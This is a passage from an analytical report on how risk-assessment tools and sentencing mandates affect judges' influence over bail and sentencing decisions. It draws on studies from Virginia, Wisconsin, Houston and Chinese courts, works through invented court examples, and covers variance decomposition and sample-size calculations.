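A mandate on judges can give other people more control over the sentence. Under the guidelines, the sentence depended heavily on facts that other people had established. Anderson and colleagues point out that an undercover officer could choose how much of a drug to buy from a suspect, and that the amount largely determined the sentence. Probation officers advised judges on how to score each case, and prosecutors decided what to charge.

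Prosecutors also controlled the main way to get a sentence below the range. In 1994, judges in Connecticut reduced 8.5% of sentences because the defendant had helped the prosecution, compared with 49.3% in eastern Pennsylvania. In Connecticut, a committee that included the chief prosecutor had to approve every request for such a reduction, so the prosecutors there worked under a mandate of their own. The two districts' cases also differed, so the committee may not explain the whole gap.

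Yang found signs that prosecutors adapted to the judge. If cases are randomly assigned and prosecutors charge everyone by the same standard, each judge in a courthouse should see about the same share of defendants facing a mandatory minimum. The standard deviation of this share between judges rose from 2.3 percentage points in 2000–03 to 3.5 in 2007–09. Yang suggests that prosecutors replaced the original charges after learning who the judge was, perhaps to stop lenient judges from going below the range.

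Yang also found that, in the last period, leaving out cases with mandatory minimums reduced the SD in sentence length from 5.3 months to 3.3 months. This is weaker evidence about prosecutors because mandatory minimums tend to apply to offences with long sentences. Without those cases, differences measured in months would shrink even if prosecutors treated every judge alike.

A mandate could reduce variation between judges but increase it between prosecutors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the choice of judge contributes an SD of 8 months to sentence length and the choice of prosecutor contributes 4. If the two are independent, the total variance is 64 + 16 = 80. A new rule then cuts the judges' SD to 4 but raises the prosecutors' SD to 8, so the total is 16 + 64 = 80. A study of judges alone would report that variance had fallen by three-quarters, but chance would affect a defendant's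 sentence as much as before.

The same thing could happen with a risk score. If judges have to follow it, the outcome may depend on which official enters the defendant's history or which prosecutor picks the charge that the software counts. An analyst should therefore measure variance between those officials as well.

### Mandates in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have mandates built into their software, such as the alerts mentioned earlier that make judges justify unusual drafts to the court's leadership. The University of Cologne account, based on fieldwork by the legal researcher Jiajun Luo, also describes systems that require judges to search for similar cases before they rule, and others that automatically suggest corrections. Judges in one Jiangsu court used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe software that drafts whole judgments.

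This is good evidence that the mandates exist, but the account gives no figures for variance between judges before and after. The software's records could supply them. If a court keeps the first draft, the alert and the final judgment, an analyst can see what the judge would have decided without the warning. But the first draft isn't completely independent, because judges who know what triggers an alert may write to avoid one. A fall in alerts could mean that judges agree with the system or that they have learned to anticipate it. Comparing courts that switched the alerts on at different dates would help, as long as all of them already had the search tool.

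The mandate is less clear in Shanghai's "206" system, which suggests sentences to prosecutors and judges based on more than 50 variables. Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that judges accepted 75.8% of prosecutors' sentencing recommendations made with the system and 65.6% of those made without it. The system might have improved the recommendations. The gap could also arise because prosecutors used the system on simpler cases, or because judges consulted the same software and saw the same suggestion.

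Wu and Lin's fieldwork suggests that several causes acted together. Prosecutors found it hard to move away from a number once they had seen it (anchoring), and the system made it easier to shift blame for a mistake. A study that measured only how often judges accepted recommendations could not separate these influences from pressure to use the system.

In Shanghai too, discretion may be moving from the judge to the plea negotiation. Wu and Lin report that defendants plead guilty in exchange for leniency in 87% of Chinese criminal cases, and that prosecutors may show them the system's prediction during negotiations. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors use it. By the time a judge sees the case, the prosecutor and the defendant may already have settled on a sentence close to the system's suggestion. Judges' sentences could then become more alike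 even if no rule required judges to follow the system.

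## Measuring human influence directly

Between-decider variance is a poor guide to human influence. It measures only how much it matters which judge hears a case. Human influence is how far human participation moves final decisions from what the tool alone would have decided. A court that has worked out why its judges became more alike therefore still doesn't know how much difference they make.

### Why variance doesn't measure influence

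Suppose that, out of all defendants, a judge releases a share u whom the tool would have detained, and detains a share s whom the tool would have released. Then

judge's release rate = tool's release rate + u − s

share of decisions the judge changed = u + s

Between-decider variance depends only on how much u − s differs from judge to judge. The table gives four versions of the invented 20-judge court. In each, the tool alone would release 70% of defendants.

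| What the judges do | Average release rate | SD between judges | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copy the tool | 70% | 0 points | 0% |
| All release the same further 15% | 85% | 0 points | 15% |
| All release the same further 7.5% and detain the same other 7.5% | 70% | 0 points | 15% |
| All copy the tool, with random slips | 64% | 4 points | 15% |

In the second version, the judges might all think the tool is too hard on first offenders. A defendant gets the same decision from any of them, but 15 in every 100 defendants go home because a human made the decision. In the third version, even the average release rate matches the tool's, so a court that looked only at rates would conclude that its judges had no influence.

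The judges in the last version mean to copy the tool but sometimes tick the wrong box. Half of them do this in 5% of cases and release 68% of defendants, while the other half do it in 25% of cases and release 60%. A defendant's chance of release now depends on which judge they get, although none of the judges has exercised any judgment.

The judges' influence determines the variance between them only when no judge ever departs from the tool, in which case the variance must be zero. Otherwise the variance is weak evidence of their influence. Suppose the SD has fallen from 8 points to 4, with half the judges releasing 66% of defendants and the other half 74%. By the limits on disagreement given earlier, the judges could have changed anywhere from 4% to 60% of the tool's decisions.

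### Virginia's leniency towards the young

Many judges in Virginia seem to have overridden a risk score in the same way. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a checklist that the state introduced in July 2002 to predict whether people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences would be convicted of another felony within three years. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommended an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only 9.

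When the tool recommended sparing a defendant, judges did so in 44% of cases. They also spared 16% of the defendants it did not recommend sparing. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be spared, whether or not the tool had recommended it.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points, so judges' discretion prevented most of the increase.

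The rise for young defendants was about as small in the half of courts where sentences responded most to the tool's cut-off, which suggests that the leniency was widespread rather than confined to a few very lenient judges. Stevenson and Doleac did not measure the variance between judges, but it would not have revealed this leniency if every judge spared young people to the same degree.

The simulation of the tool alone still includes some human judgment. The tool had no specific advice for people with higher scores, so the researchers assigned them the sentence that judges typically gave to people with the same score and guideline sentence. Prosecutors also negotiated many of the sentences, so not all of the leniency came from judges.

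The tool's effect on sentences weakened over time. The jump in sentence length at the tool's cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges spared incarceration fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones. In an earlier study, one Virginia judge dismissively compared using risk assessment to going to psychics.

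### What to measure instead

The simplest direct measure is the share of final decisions that differ from the tool's. To calculate it, a court has to save the tool's output for every case and count departures in both directions, because opposite departures cancel out in the release rate. This measure doesn't distinguish judgment from carelessness. Two courts in the table changed 15% of decisions on purpose, and another changed 15% by accident.

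An analyst can separate the two by checking whether departures from the tool are related to features of the case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful information that a tool lacks, such as a defendant's remorse or gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's tiredness. If judges depart from the tool because they know more, they should override it more often when it is wrong, which is the test for selective override described earlier.

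Evidence from Virginia shows that this test is too narrow on its own. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score using more detail about criminal history, but it did not help predict whom the judges would spare, so they found no sign that judges were correcting the tool's risk estimates. Judges were, however, more likely to spare defendants who were young, female or unemployed. The tool already took age, sex and employment into account, but it counted youth as raising risk, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy.

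In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call these departures "suggestive of alternative objectives". An analyst who looked only for new information might have dismissed them as noise. It is more useful to check whether judges repeatedly depart from the tool in the same kinds of case, a pattern that superior knowledge or different values can produce but random slips would not.

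Human influence can also reflect prejudice. Among defendants whom the tool did not recommend sparing, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. A court should want to know about this influence too.

The remaining measure is the effect on outcomes. In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' overrides mostly made misconduct more common. In Virginia, introducing the tool did not robustly reduce reoffending, probably partly because judges were lenient towards the young. Defendants who scored just above the cut-off, and so were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. Sparing young people therefore probably allowed some crimes that incarceration would have prevented. Whether this leniency was a mistake also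 depends on how much weight a sentence should give to a young person's lower culpability, a question that can't be settled with reoffending data.

### Comparing the judge, the tool and the two together

Measuring how far the tool has changed the judges' decisions requires comparing a human working alone, the tool working alone and a human working with the tool. Counting departures doesn't show how large that change is.

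Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, made this comparison with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. The tool scored each defendant and recommended one of these options. The judge saw its output in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random. The researchers also calculated the recommendation in the other cases but didn't show it to the judge.

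| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both choose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and tool both choose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chooses release, tool chooses cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chooses cash bail, tool chooses release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Even with the tool, the judge decided differently from it in about a quarter of cases. Only one judge took part, so there was no variance between judges to measure, but the judge's influence was easy to see.

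The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in about 70% of cases even when the judge hadn't seen it (left-hand column), so most of the agreement in the right-hand column doesn't come from following advice. The tool reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, or nearly a fifth. In the earlier model for yes-or-no decisions, that corresponds to an advice weight of about 0.2. The share of defendants required to post cash bail barely changed (25.2% without the tool and 25.6% with it), so comparing rates would have missed the effect.

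The trial also measured accuracy. Because the judge saw the tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases, the researchers could calculate the change in errors using data on released defendants alone, as described earlier. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

Judging the tool alone is harder because it never decided a case. The researchers could see how people behaved without bail only if the judge had released them.

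In 1,000 cases with the disagreements in the left-hand column, the judge releases 207 people for whom the tool recommended bail. Suppose 50 of them commit a new crime. The judge was then right about 157 and wrong about 50, which is 107 fewer errors than the tool. For the 94 people on whom the judge set bail but the tool recommended release, the judge could have made anywhere from 94 fewer errors than the tool to 94 more. Overall, the judge made between 13 and 201 fewer errors than the tool would have, so the judge ranks ahead even though the range is wide.

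In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. When the outcome was new crime, the judge alone was clearly preferable if an unnecessary bail requirement is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. Below that figure, the data couldn't show which was better.

These results come from one judge and about 40% of the trial's cases, so they are weak evidence about judges in general. The analysis also classifies a decision as right or wrong based only on what the defendant would do if released without bail. It leaves out whether bail would have prevented the crime, which matters because some defendants pay bail and go home.

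Seeing the tool in some cases may also affect how a judge uses it in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* argues that a judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike, but might follow it if it appeared every time. The judge may also pay less attention if the tool often flags people as high-risk or makes visible mistakes. A trial could then understate how much influence the tool would have in daily use. One remedy is to show the score to different judges in different shares of their cases, but this requires many more judges.

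Despite these limits, leaving out any of the three arms can be misleading. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) reviewed experiments that compared all three. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A hospital that compared its doctors only with and without an AI might see an improvement and miss that the AI did better without them.

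### Predictable decisions can still involve judgment

If a simple formula can predict a judge's decisions, the judge may seem to add nothing a machine couldn't. In their study of bail decisions in the Houston area, Manchanda and colleagues tested how predictable 21 magistrates were. For each magistrate, they fitted a decision tree, a kind of flowchart, with at most five questions in a row about things like age, pending cases and earlier bail violations. The trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of them.

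These figures make the magistrates look more predictable than they are, because the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their good models could predict. If a tree matches 70% of all decisions, dropping 18% of the cases, all of which it got wrong, raises its accuracy to 85% without improving the tree. Before the removal, the best model's accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99%, depending on the magistrate.

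Some of those cases contained clerical errors, so removing them makes sense for finding a magistrate's usual rules. But others are the cases in which a human could make a difference. In one pair, two people faced the same class of family assault charge and had similar records in the data. The magistrate released one but not the other, because the other person's assault was more severe. A tool with only the recorded data would have had little basis for treating them differently.

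Each magistrate's trees usually fitted the other magistrates poorly. One magistrate's trees were wrong in about 6% of that magistrate's own cases, but far more often when applied to two colleagues. A few pairs of magistrates were more alike. All 21 took age into account, but they differed in how much weight they gave it and in what else they considered. No single formula could have represented the whole bench, and choosing one would have meant choosing whose priorities to follow.

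Even a perfectly predictable decision can rest on judgment. Some magistrates tended to release people whom the immigration authorities wanted to hold. Their written reasons suggest that they expected those authorities to take over the case. A decision tree can capture this habit in a single question, but somebody had to think of the reason for it. The same is true of sparing young defendants in Virginia. Judges' influence depends on how far their rules differ from the tool's, and even a very predictable rule can differ greatly from the tool's. Random slips make decisions less predictable without adding any judgment.

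### Influence over the tool itself

People also influence decisions before any case arrives, by choosing what the tool predicts, which facts it uses and where to set its thresholds. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of a threshold as "a normative rather than an empirical matter". Data can show that a defendant has a 35% risk of reoffending, but someone has to decide whether 35% counts as high.

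In Virginia, the legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the cut-off to select the quarter with the lowest risk scores. It raised the cut-off by three points in 2004. The commission also chose to have the tool predict any new felony conviction. If it had chosen only violent crimes, the tool might have ranked people differently. In Dane County, a separate formula turned the risk scores into a recommendation, taking into account local resources and how much risk the county would tolerate.

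Influence through the tool's cut-off does not show up in overrides or in the variance between judges. Suppose the 20 judges copy the tool exactly, and the legislature moves the cut-off so that the tool releases 80% of defendants instead of 70%. The legislature has changed 10% of decisions, though no judge has overridden the tool. An analyst can measure this influence by running the same cases through the tool with each cut-off and counting the recommendations that change.

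How much a change to the tool affects defendants depends on the weight judges give its advice. With an advice weight of 0.2, as in Dane County, a new cut-off that recommends release for another 10% of defendants raises the actual release rate by only 2 percentage points. Virginia removed the questions about social and economic circumstances from its tool in 2013. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending changed as a result. This may be because sentences hardly responded to the tool's cut-off by then.

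Judges can even use a tool to do the opposite of what its designers intended. Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence for people with high scores. After the state introduced it, the chance of incarceration for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges some political cover for leniency.

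Control over the tool's settings is only a partial substitute for discretion in individual cases. A legislature can decide that people under 23 deserve more leniency, but it can't notice that a particular 22-year-old planned the crime and recruited the others. Judges also usually don't control the settings, so humans as a whole may keep their influence while judges lose theirs, as when mandates move discretion to prosecutors.

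### When a drop is evidence of lost influence

The worry about human control is most serious when several findings occur together. Suppose the SD between the 20 judges falls from 8 points to 1, they override 1% of recommendations, and their overrides are no more accurate than random ones. Suppose also that the company that sells the tool sets its cut-offs, and nobody at the court or in the legislature can change them.

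In this court, the judges hardly change any decisions, the few changes they make don't draw on useful knowledge, and no public official controls the tool's settings. Together, these facts are strong evidence that the judges have little influence left. Low variance or a low override rate could be harmless by itself, as in the earlier examples, and fixed cut-offs matter less if judges are willing to depart from them.

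To show that judges lost influence because of the tool, the court needs to know what they would decide without it. If judges who don't see the recommendation disagree with it in 30% of cases, the tool has displaced much human judgment, but if they disagree in only 2%, they had little influence to lose. The court should check the uninformative overrides as before, using enough cases to rule out chance, since 1% of 10,000 decisions is only 100 overrides.

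Judges who almost never override the tool might still step in if it went badly wrong, for example by suddenly recommending detention for everyone. The court can test this by giving them old files with recommendations known to be wrong. If the judges follow those too, they offer little protection against the tool's errors.

Results may improve even when people lose influence, as they probably would have in the court that Angelova and colleagues studied. But a lower misconduct rate doesn't address the objection that a company, rather than a judge or a legislature, is deciding how much risk justifies jailing someone.

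## A worked diagnosis of one drop in variance

In the invented court of 20 judges, the standard deviation (SD) of the judges' release rates fell from 8 percentage points to 4 after the court adopted a risk tool. Suppose the court has already ruled out chance, a new mix of cases and turnover on the bench, so the judges really did converge. The table gives the predictions of the five explanations. Within a column, cells that share a letter contain the same prediction, so that column can't separate those explanations.

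| | Outcomes at the same detention rate | Overrides | Effect of the recommendation when the score stays fixed | Performance without the tool | Timing of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Better | Mostly right (b) | Little or none (c) | Same or better (e) | From launch (f) |
| Anchoring on the score | Depends on the tool (a) | Rare even when the tool is wrong | Little or none (c) | Same (e) | From launch (f) |
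| Defensive conformity | Depends on the tool (a) | Few, but mostly right (b) | Large (d) | Same (e) | When recommendations start, often at launch (f) |
| Lost skill | Slowly worse | Less and less often right | Little at first (c) | Worse | Months after launch |
| Mandate | Depends on the tool (a) | Few, but mostly right (b) | Large (d) | Same (e) | On the date of the rule |

No single column distinguishes all five explanations. Defensive conformity and a mandate match in every column except the last, because in both cases deciders risk consequences for disagreeing with the tool. Performance without the tool only distinguishes lost skill from the other four.

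The evidence for the rows is uneven. The evidence for the accuracy row is that the breast radiologists found more cancers with AI without recalling more healthy women. The evidence for the anchoring row is that the British readers overlooked cancers their AI had missed, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The lost-skill row has the weakest evidence, since the Polish colonoscopy study supports it and the Norwegian one doesn't. The evidence for the mandate row comes from the federal sentencing guidelines.

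Evidence for defensive conformity comes from Albright's study of Kentucky's bail recommendations and, more directly, from elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed, which suggests that they were responding to public scrutiny rather than to new information about the defendants.

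### Two courts with the same drop

The data in this comparison are invented. Courts A and B each have 20 judges who decided 10,000 cases in the year before launch and 10,000 in the year after. In another 4,000 randomly chosen cases after launch, each court showed its judges the score but hid the recommendation. At the end of the year, every judge decided 50 old files without the tool, as did judges elsewhere who had never had a tool. The files all concerned people who had been free before trial, so the court knew how each case had turned out. The SDs exclude sampling error, so 8 and 4 appear as 7.7 and 3.4.

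| Invented data | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| SD between judges, before and after | 7.7 and 3.4 points | 7.7 and 3.4 points |
| Defendants detained, before and after | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Defendants released who then misbehaved, as a share of all cases, before and after | 15% and 13% | 15% and 15% |
| Cases in which the tool recommends detention | 30% | 26% |
| Recommendations overridden | 16% | 10% |
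| Releases against the tool's advice that turned out well | 560 of 800 | 210 of 300 |
| Agreement with the recommendation, shown and hidden | 84% and 83% | 90% and 78% |
| SD with the recommendation hidden | 3.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Correct on old files without the tool, compared with judges who never had it | 71% and 70% | 69% and 70% |
| New rules during the year | None | None |

Court A's judges detained as many people as before, but fewer of those they released got into trouble. Out of every 100 defendants, they now correctly detain two more and wrongly detain two fewer. With this many cases, chance would rarely move the figure by more than one point, so the judges probably became more accurate, unless defendants in general became better behaved.

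The judges in Court A had no new rule to obey. Hiding the recommendation made almost no difference, so fear of contradicting it can't explain much of the drop in variance. The judges did about as well on the old files as people who had never used a tool, although a test of this size could miss a loss of up to about four points.

The remaining explanation is anchoring on the score, since judges who lean too heavily on a good tool also get better results. The overrides are evidence against anchoring. When Court A's judges released defendants against the tool's advice, 70% of the releases turned out well. If the judges had instead picked the same number at random from the defendants the tool advised against releasing, only about 50% would have turned out well, according to an estimate based on the most lenient judges.

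The old files provide another check. After giving their own answers, Court A's judges saw the tool's recommendations and could change their minds. They had disagreed with the tool on 300 of the 1,000 answers, and it was right on half of those. They switched on 90 of the 150 answers where the tool was right and on 30 of the 150 where it was wrong. Heavily anchored judges would have switched often in both groups. After switching, Court A's judges were right on 77% of the answers, compared with 71% for either the judges or the tool alone. The most likely diagnosis is that the judges converged because the tool's score contained useful information and they used it with some care.

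Court B's judges became more alike without becoming measurably more accurate. Anyone who checked only the SD and the overrides would think the court had done just as well, since 70% of its releases against advice also turned out well. When the court hid the recommendation but left the score on the screen, agreement with the tool fell by 12 points and the SD went most of the way back to its old level. The variance regained about 37 of the 48 points it had lost.

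The score was visible throughout, so neither its accuracy nor anchoring on it can account for most of Court B's convergence. Lost skill is also a poor fit, because judges who could no longer assess defendants for themselves would be unlikely to return so close to their old spread. No rule was in force, so defensive conformity is the main candidate. The direction of the overrides also fits, since judges detained 700 people whom the tool would have released and released only 300 whom it would have detained. But this bench was already stricter than the tool, which would produce the same pattern even without defensive conformity.

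Judges might also treat the recommendation as an instruction, or as a convenient default on a busy day. Court B could ask them to enter their own estimate of each defendant's risk. If these estimates are the same whether or not the recommendation is visible, the recommendation is changing their decisions without changing their beliefs about risk. If its effect grows before elections, convenience is a poor explanation, because following a default saves the same effort all year.

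In both courts, the gap between shown and hidden cases may misstate the effect of removing the recommendation altogether. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* warns that judges may respond differently to advice they see only in some cases.

### A drop that comes in two steps

Now suppose, in another invented court, that the SD falls from 8 to 6 when the tool arrives in January, and from 6 to 4 when the chief judge makes written reasons compulsory for overrides in September. Each step is 2 points, but variance is the square of the SD, so the steps are unequal on that scale:

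drop at launch = 8² − 6² = 64 − 36 = 28

drop at the rule = 6² − 4² = 36 − 16 = 20

Of the 48-point drop in variance, 28 points (58%) came at launch and 20 (42%) came when the rule began. These shares show when the variance fell. They don't establish that the tool caused 58% of the convergence and the rule 42%, because several things could make the timing misleading.

The first is a trend. If the SD fell steadily from 9 points to 3 over three equal periods, it would also average 8, 6 and 4, without a sudden drop at either date. Monthly or quarterly figures can reveal this, but they are noisy. For a judge who hears 125 cases in a quarter, the sampling error in the release rate is about 4 points, as large as the SD in the final period.

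Something else may also have happened in September. Perhaps the chief judge ordered written reasons because a released defendant had committed a notorious crime in August. Judges would then have become more fearful around the time the rule began. New policies also often arrive together, as Kentucky's bail changes did in 2011.

Even with clear dates, each step can have more than one cause. The launch could have brought better information, anchoring and fear of blame at the same time. Having to write reasons for an override adds work, but it also leaves a record that a nervous judge may worry about, and it may make some judges think harder about the override.

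The split also depends on the order of events. Suppose the tool always multiplies the SD by three-quarters and requiring reasons always multiplies it by two-thirds. A court can't require reasons for overriding a tool it doesn't have, but it could first require reasons for departing from its bail guidelines and adopt the tool later. If that rule has the same effect as the override rule, the SD still ends at 4, but the tool accounts for less of the drop.

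| Order | Variance removed by the tool | Variance removed by compulsory reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first | 28 | 20 |
| Compulsory reasons first | 12 | 36 |

The tool's share of the drop is 58% in one court and 26% in the other, even though it does the same thing in both. Whichever change comes first has more variance to remove. Averaging the two orders gives the tool a 42% share, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show what either change would have done alone.

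The order may also change how judges respond. Judges who had watched the tool make mistakes for eight months may have been following it less by September. If so, the rule might have kept the SD from rising again as well as lowering it. If the rule had begun in January, the judges might have followed the tool before they had formed an opinion of it.

To find what caused each step, the court should run the tests in the table on each one separately. Suppose released defendants who misbehave fall from 15% of all cases to 13% at launch and stay at 13% after September, when overrides in close cases become rare. The first step would look like better accuracy and the second like a mandate. The court could check the second explanation by suspending the rule for a random half of the judges while everyone keeps the tool. If the SD goes back towards 6 in that half and stays at 4 in the other, the rule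 caused the second step.

### How many cases a diagnosis takes

An override helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, so a natural test is whether more than 50% of overrides are right. The number needed depends on how far the true share is from 50%. The formula in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian veterinary research institute, is

overrides needed = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

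Here p₀ is the benchmark of 50% and p₁ is the true share of overrides that are right. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 60% of overrides are right, the test needs 194 overrides. At Court A's override rate of 16%, collecting them takes about 1,200 cases.

Courts usually need more than that, because nobody can grade an override that put a person in jail. Only half of Court A's overrides were releases, so it needs twice as many cases to get the same number that can be graded.

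| True share of right overrides | Overrides needed | Cases if the court can grade every override | Cases if it can grade half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 60% | 194 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 70% | 47 | 300 | 600 |

A whole court can reach these sample sizes, but a single judge often can't. A judge with 500 cases a year makes about 80 overrides, of which the court can grade 40. If 60% of that judge's overrides are right, a test on 40 of them has only about a 24% chance of detecting it, and the judge would need nearly five years to reach 194 graded overrides. If the court tested all 20 judges separately, about one would look significantly better or worse by chance, even if each judge were right in exactly 50% of overrides. Angelova and colleagues, who had about 600 cases per judge, reported the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm and avoided verdicts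 on individuals.

Pooling the judges helps, but less than it seems, because overrides by the same judge tend to resemble one another. The manual for *power oneproportion*, a command in the statistics package Stata, refers users to a separate version for such clustered data. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of overrides per judge and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 judges and a modest ρ of 0.05, the requirement rises from 194 overrides to about 358, which would take some 2,200 cases even if the court can grade every override.

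The benchmark for judging these releases also differs between courts. In Court A, releasing people at random against the tool's advice would turn out well 50% of the time. In a court where most of the people the tool recommends detaining would have behaved, random releases might turn out well 80% of the time. A judge there who was right on 70% of releases against the tool's advice would be doing worse than chance.

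Changes of mind can be rarer than overrides. Rosbach and colleagues collected 560 AI-aided estimates from pathologists, and only 67 crossed a 25% threshold to the side the AI's estimate was on. The change was for the better in 29 cases and for the worse in 38. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so even this carefully recorded experiment can't show whether such switches did more harm than good.

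Detecting a change in outcomes also requires a large sample. To detect Court A's fall from 15% to 13% with 80% power, an analyst needs about 4,700 cases before launch and another 4,700 after.

### What to log from the first day

Most of these tests depend on records that nobody can recreate later.

| Record | What the court can still do without it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The score and recommendation, as the judge saw them | Measure the spread between judges and the outcomes | Override counts, unless it kept the old software and inputs and can run them again |
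| Any judgment made before the advice | Estimate the tool's average effect by hiding it in random cases | Knowledge of which judges changed their minds, and on which cases |
| The final decision, with the judge's name and the time | Reconstruct most releases from jail records | The difference between a judge who ordered detention and a defendant who couldn't pay bail |
| The reason for each departure | Test whether overrides turn out well and whether they follow a pattern | Most of the evidence on whether the judge doubted the score or had a different aim |
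| Outages | Test judges on old files or in planned periods without the tool | An unannounced test of unaided work, and a clean count of cases with advice |
| Changes to rules and software | Compare judges' accuracy and overrides over the whole period | The ability to match a drop to its cause by date |

A judge's decision before seeing the advice is the record courts are least likely to have. Without it, they can't tell whether the advice influenced the judge or the judge already agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and in 20 of them people decided once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Even with both decisions recorded, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a case can't show whether someone relied on the advice if their first decision already matched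 it. A busy court could ask judges to record their first decisions in a random tenth of cases, which would also show whether writing them down changes what judges do.

If first judgments are missing, a comparison group without the tool can partly replace them. In a model that Berger and colleagues use, people never abandon an answer that the AI agrees with. It follows that

switch rate when the tool is right = (accuracy with tool − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

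switch rate when the tool is wrong = 1 − (accuracy with tool / accuracy without)

An analyst calculates the first line using only cases the tool gets right, and the second using cases it gets wrong. Suppose that, where the tool is right, judges are correct 70% of the time without it and 82% with it. They must have accepted its correction in 12 of every 30 cases they would otherwise have got wrong, or 40%. If their accuracy falls from 60% to 48% where the tool is wrong, they gave up a right answer in 12 of every 60 cases they would otherwise have got right, or 20%. Both calculations need comparable cases with known outcomes, so a court would again have to use old files.

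The two rates also separate the ability to recognise bad advice from a general readiness to take any advice. Converting each rate to SDs on a normal curve, written z, gives

discrimination = z(switch rate when right) − z(switch rate when wrong)

reluctance = −½ × (z(switch rate when right) + z(switch rate when wrong))

Court A's judges switched to good advice 60% of the time and to bad advice 20% of the time, which gives them scores of 1.1 for discrimination and 0.3 for reluctance. The average rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets were 34% and 20%, which give scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The people in those datasets were worse than Court A's judges at spotting good advice and more reluctant to accept it. Anchored judges would score low on discrimination and below zero on reluctance.

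The law won't guarantee these records. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, and applies to the first group of them from 2 December 2027. It lists purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but doesn't mention first judgments or reasons for overrides. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations using such systems must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A court that deleted its logs after six months would have none from the launch by the time it could compare one full year with the next.
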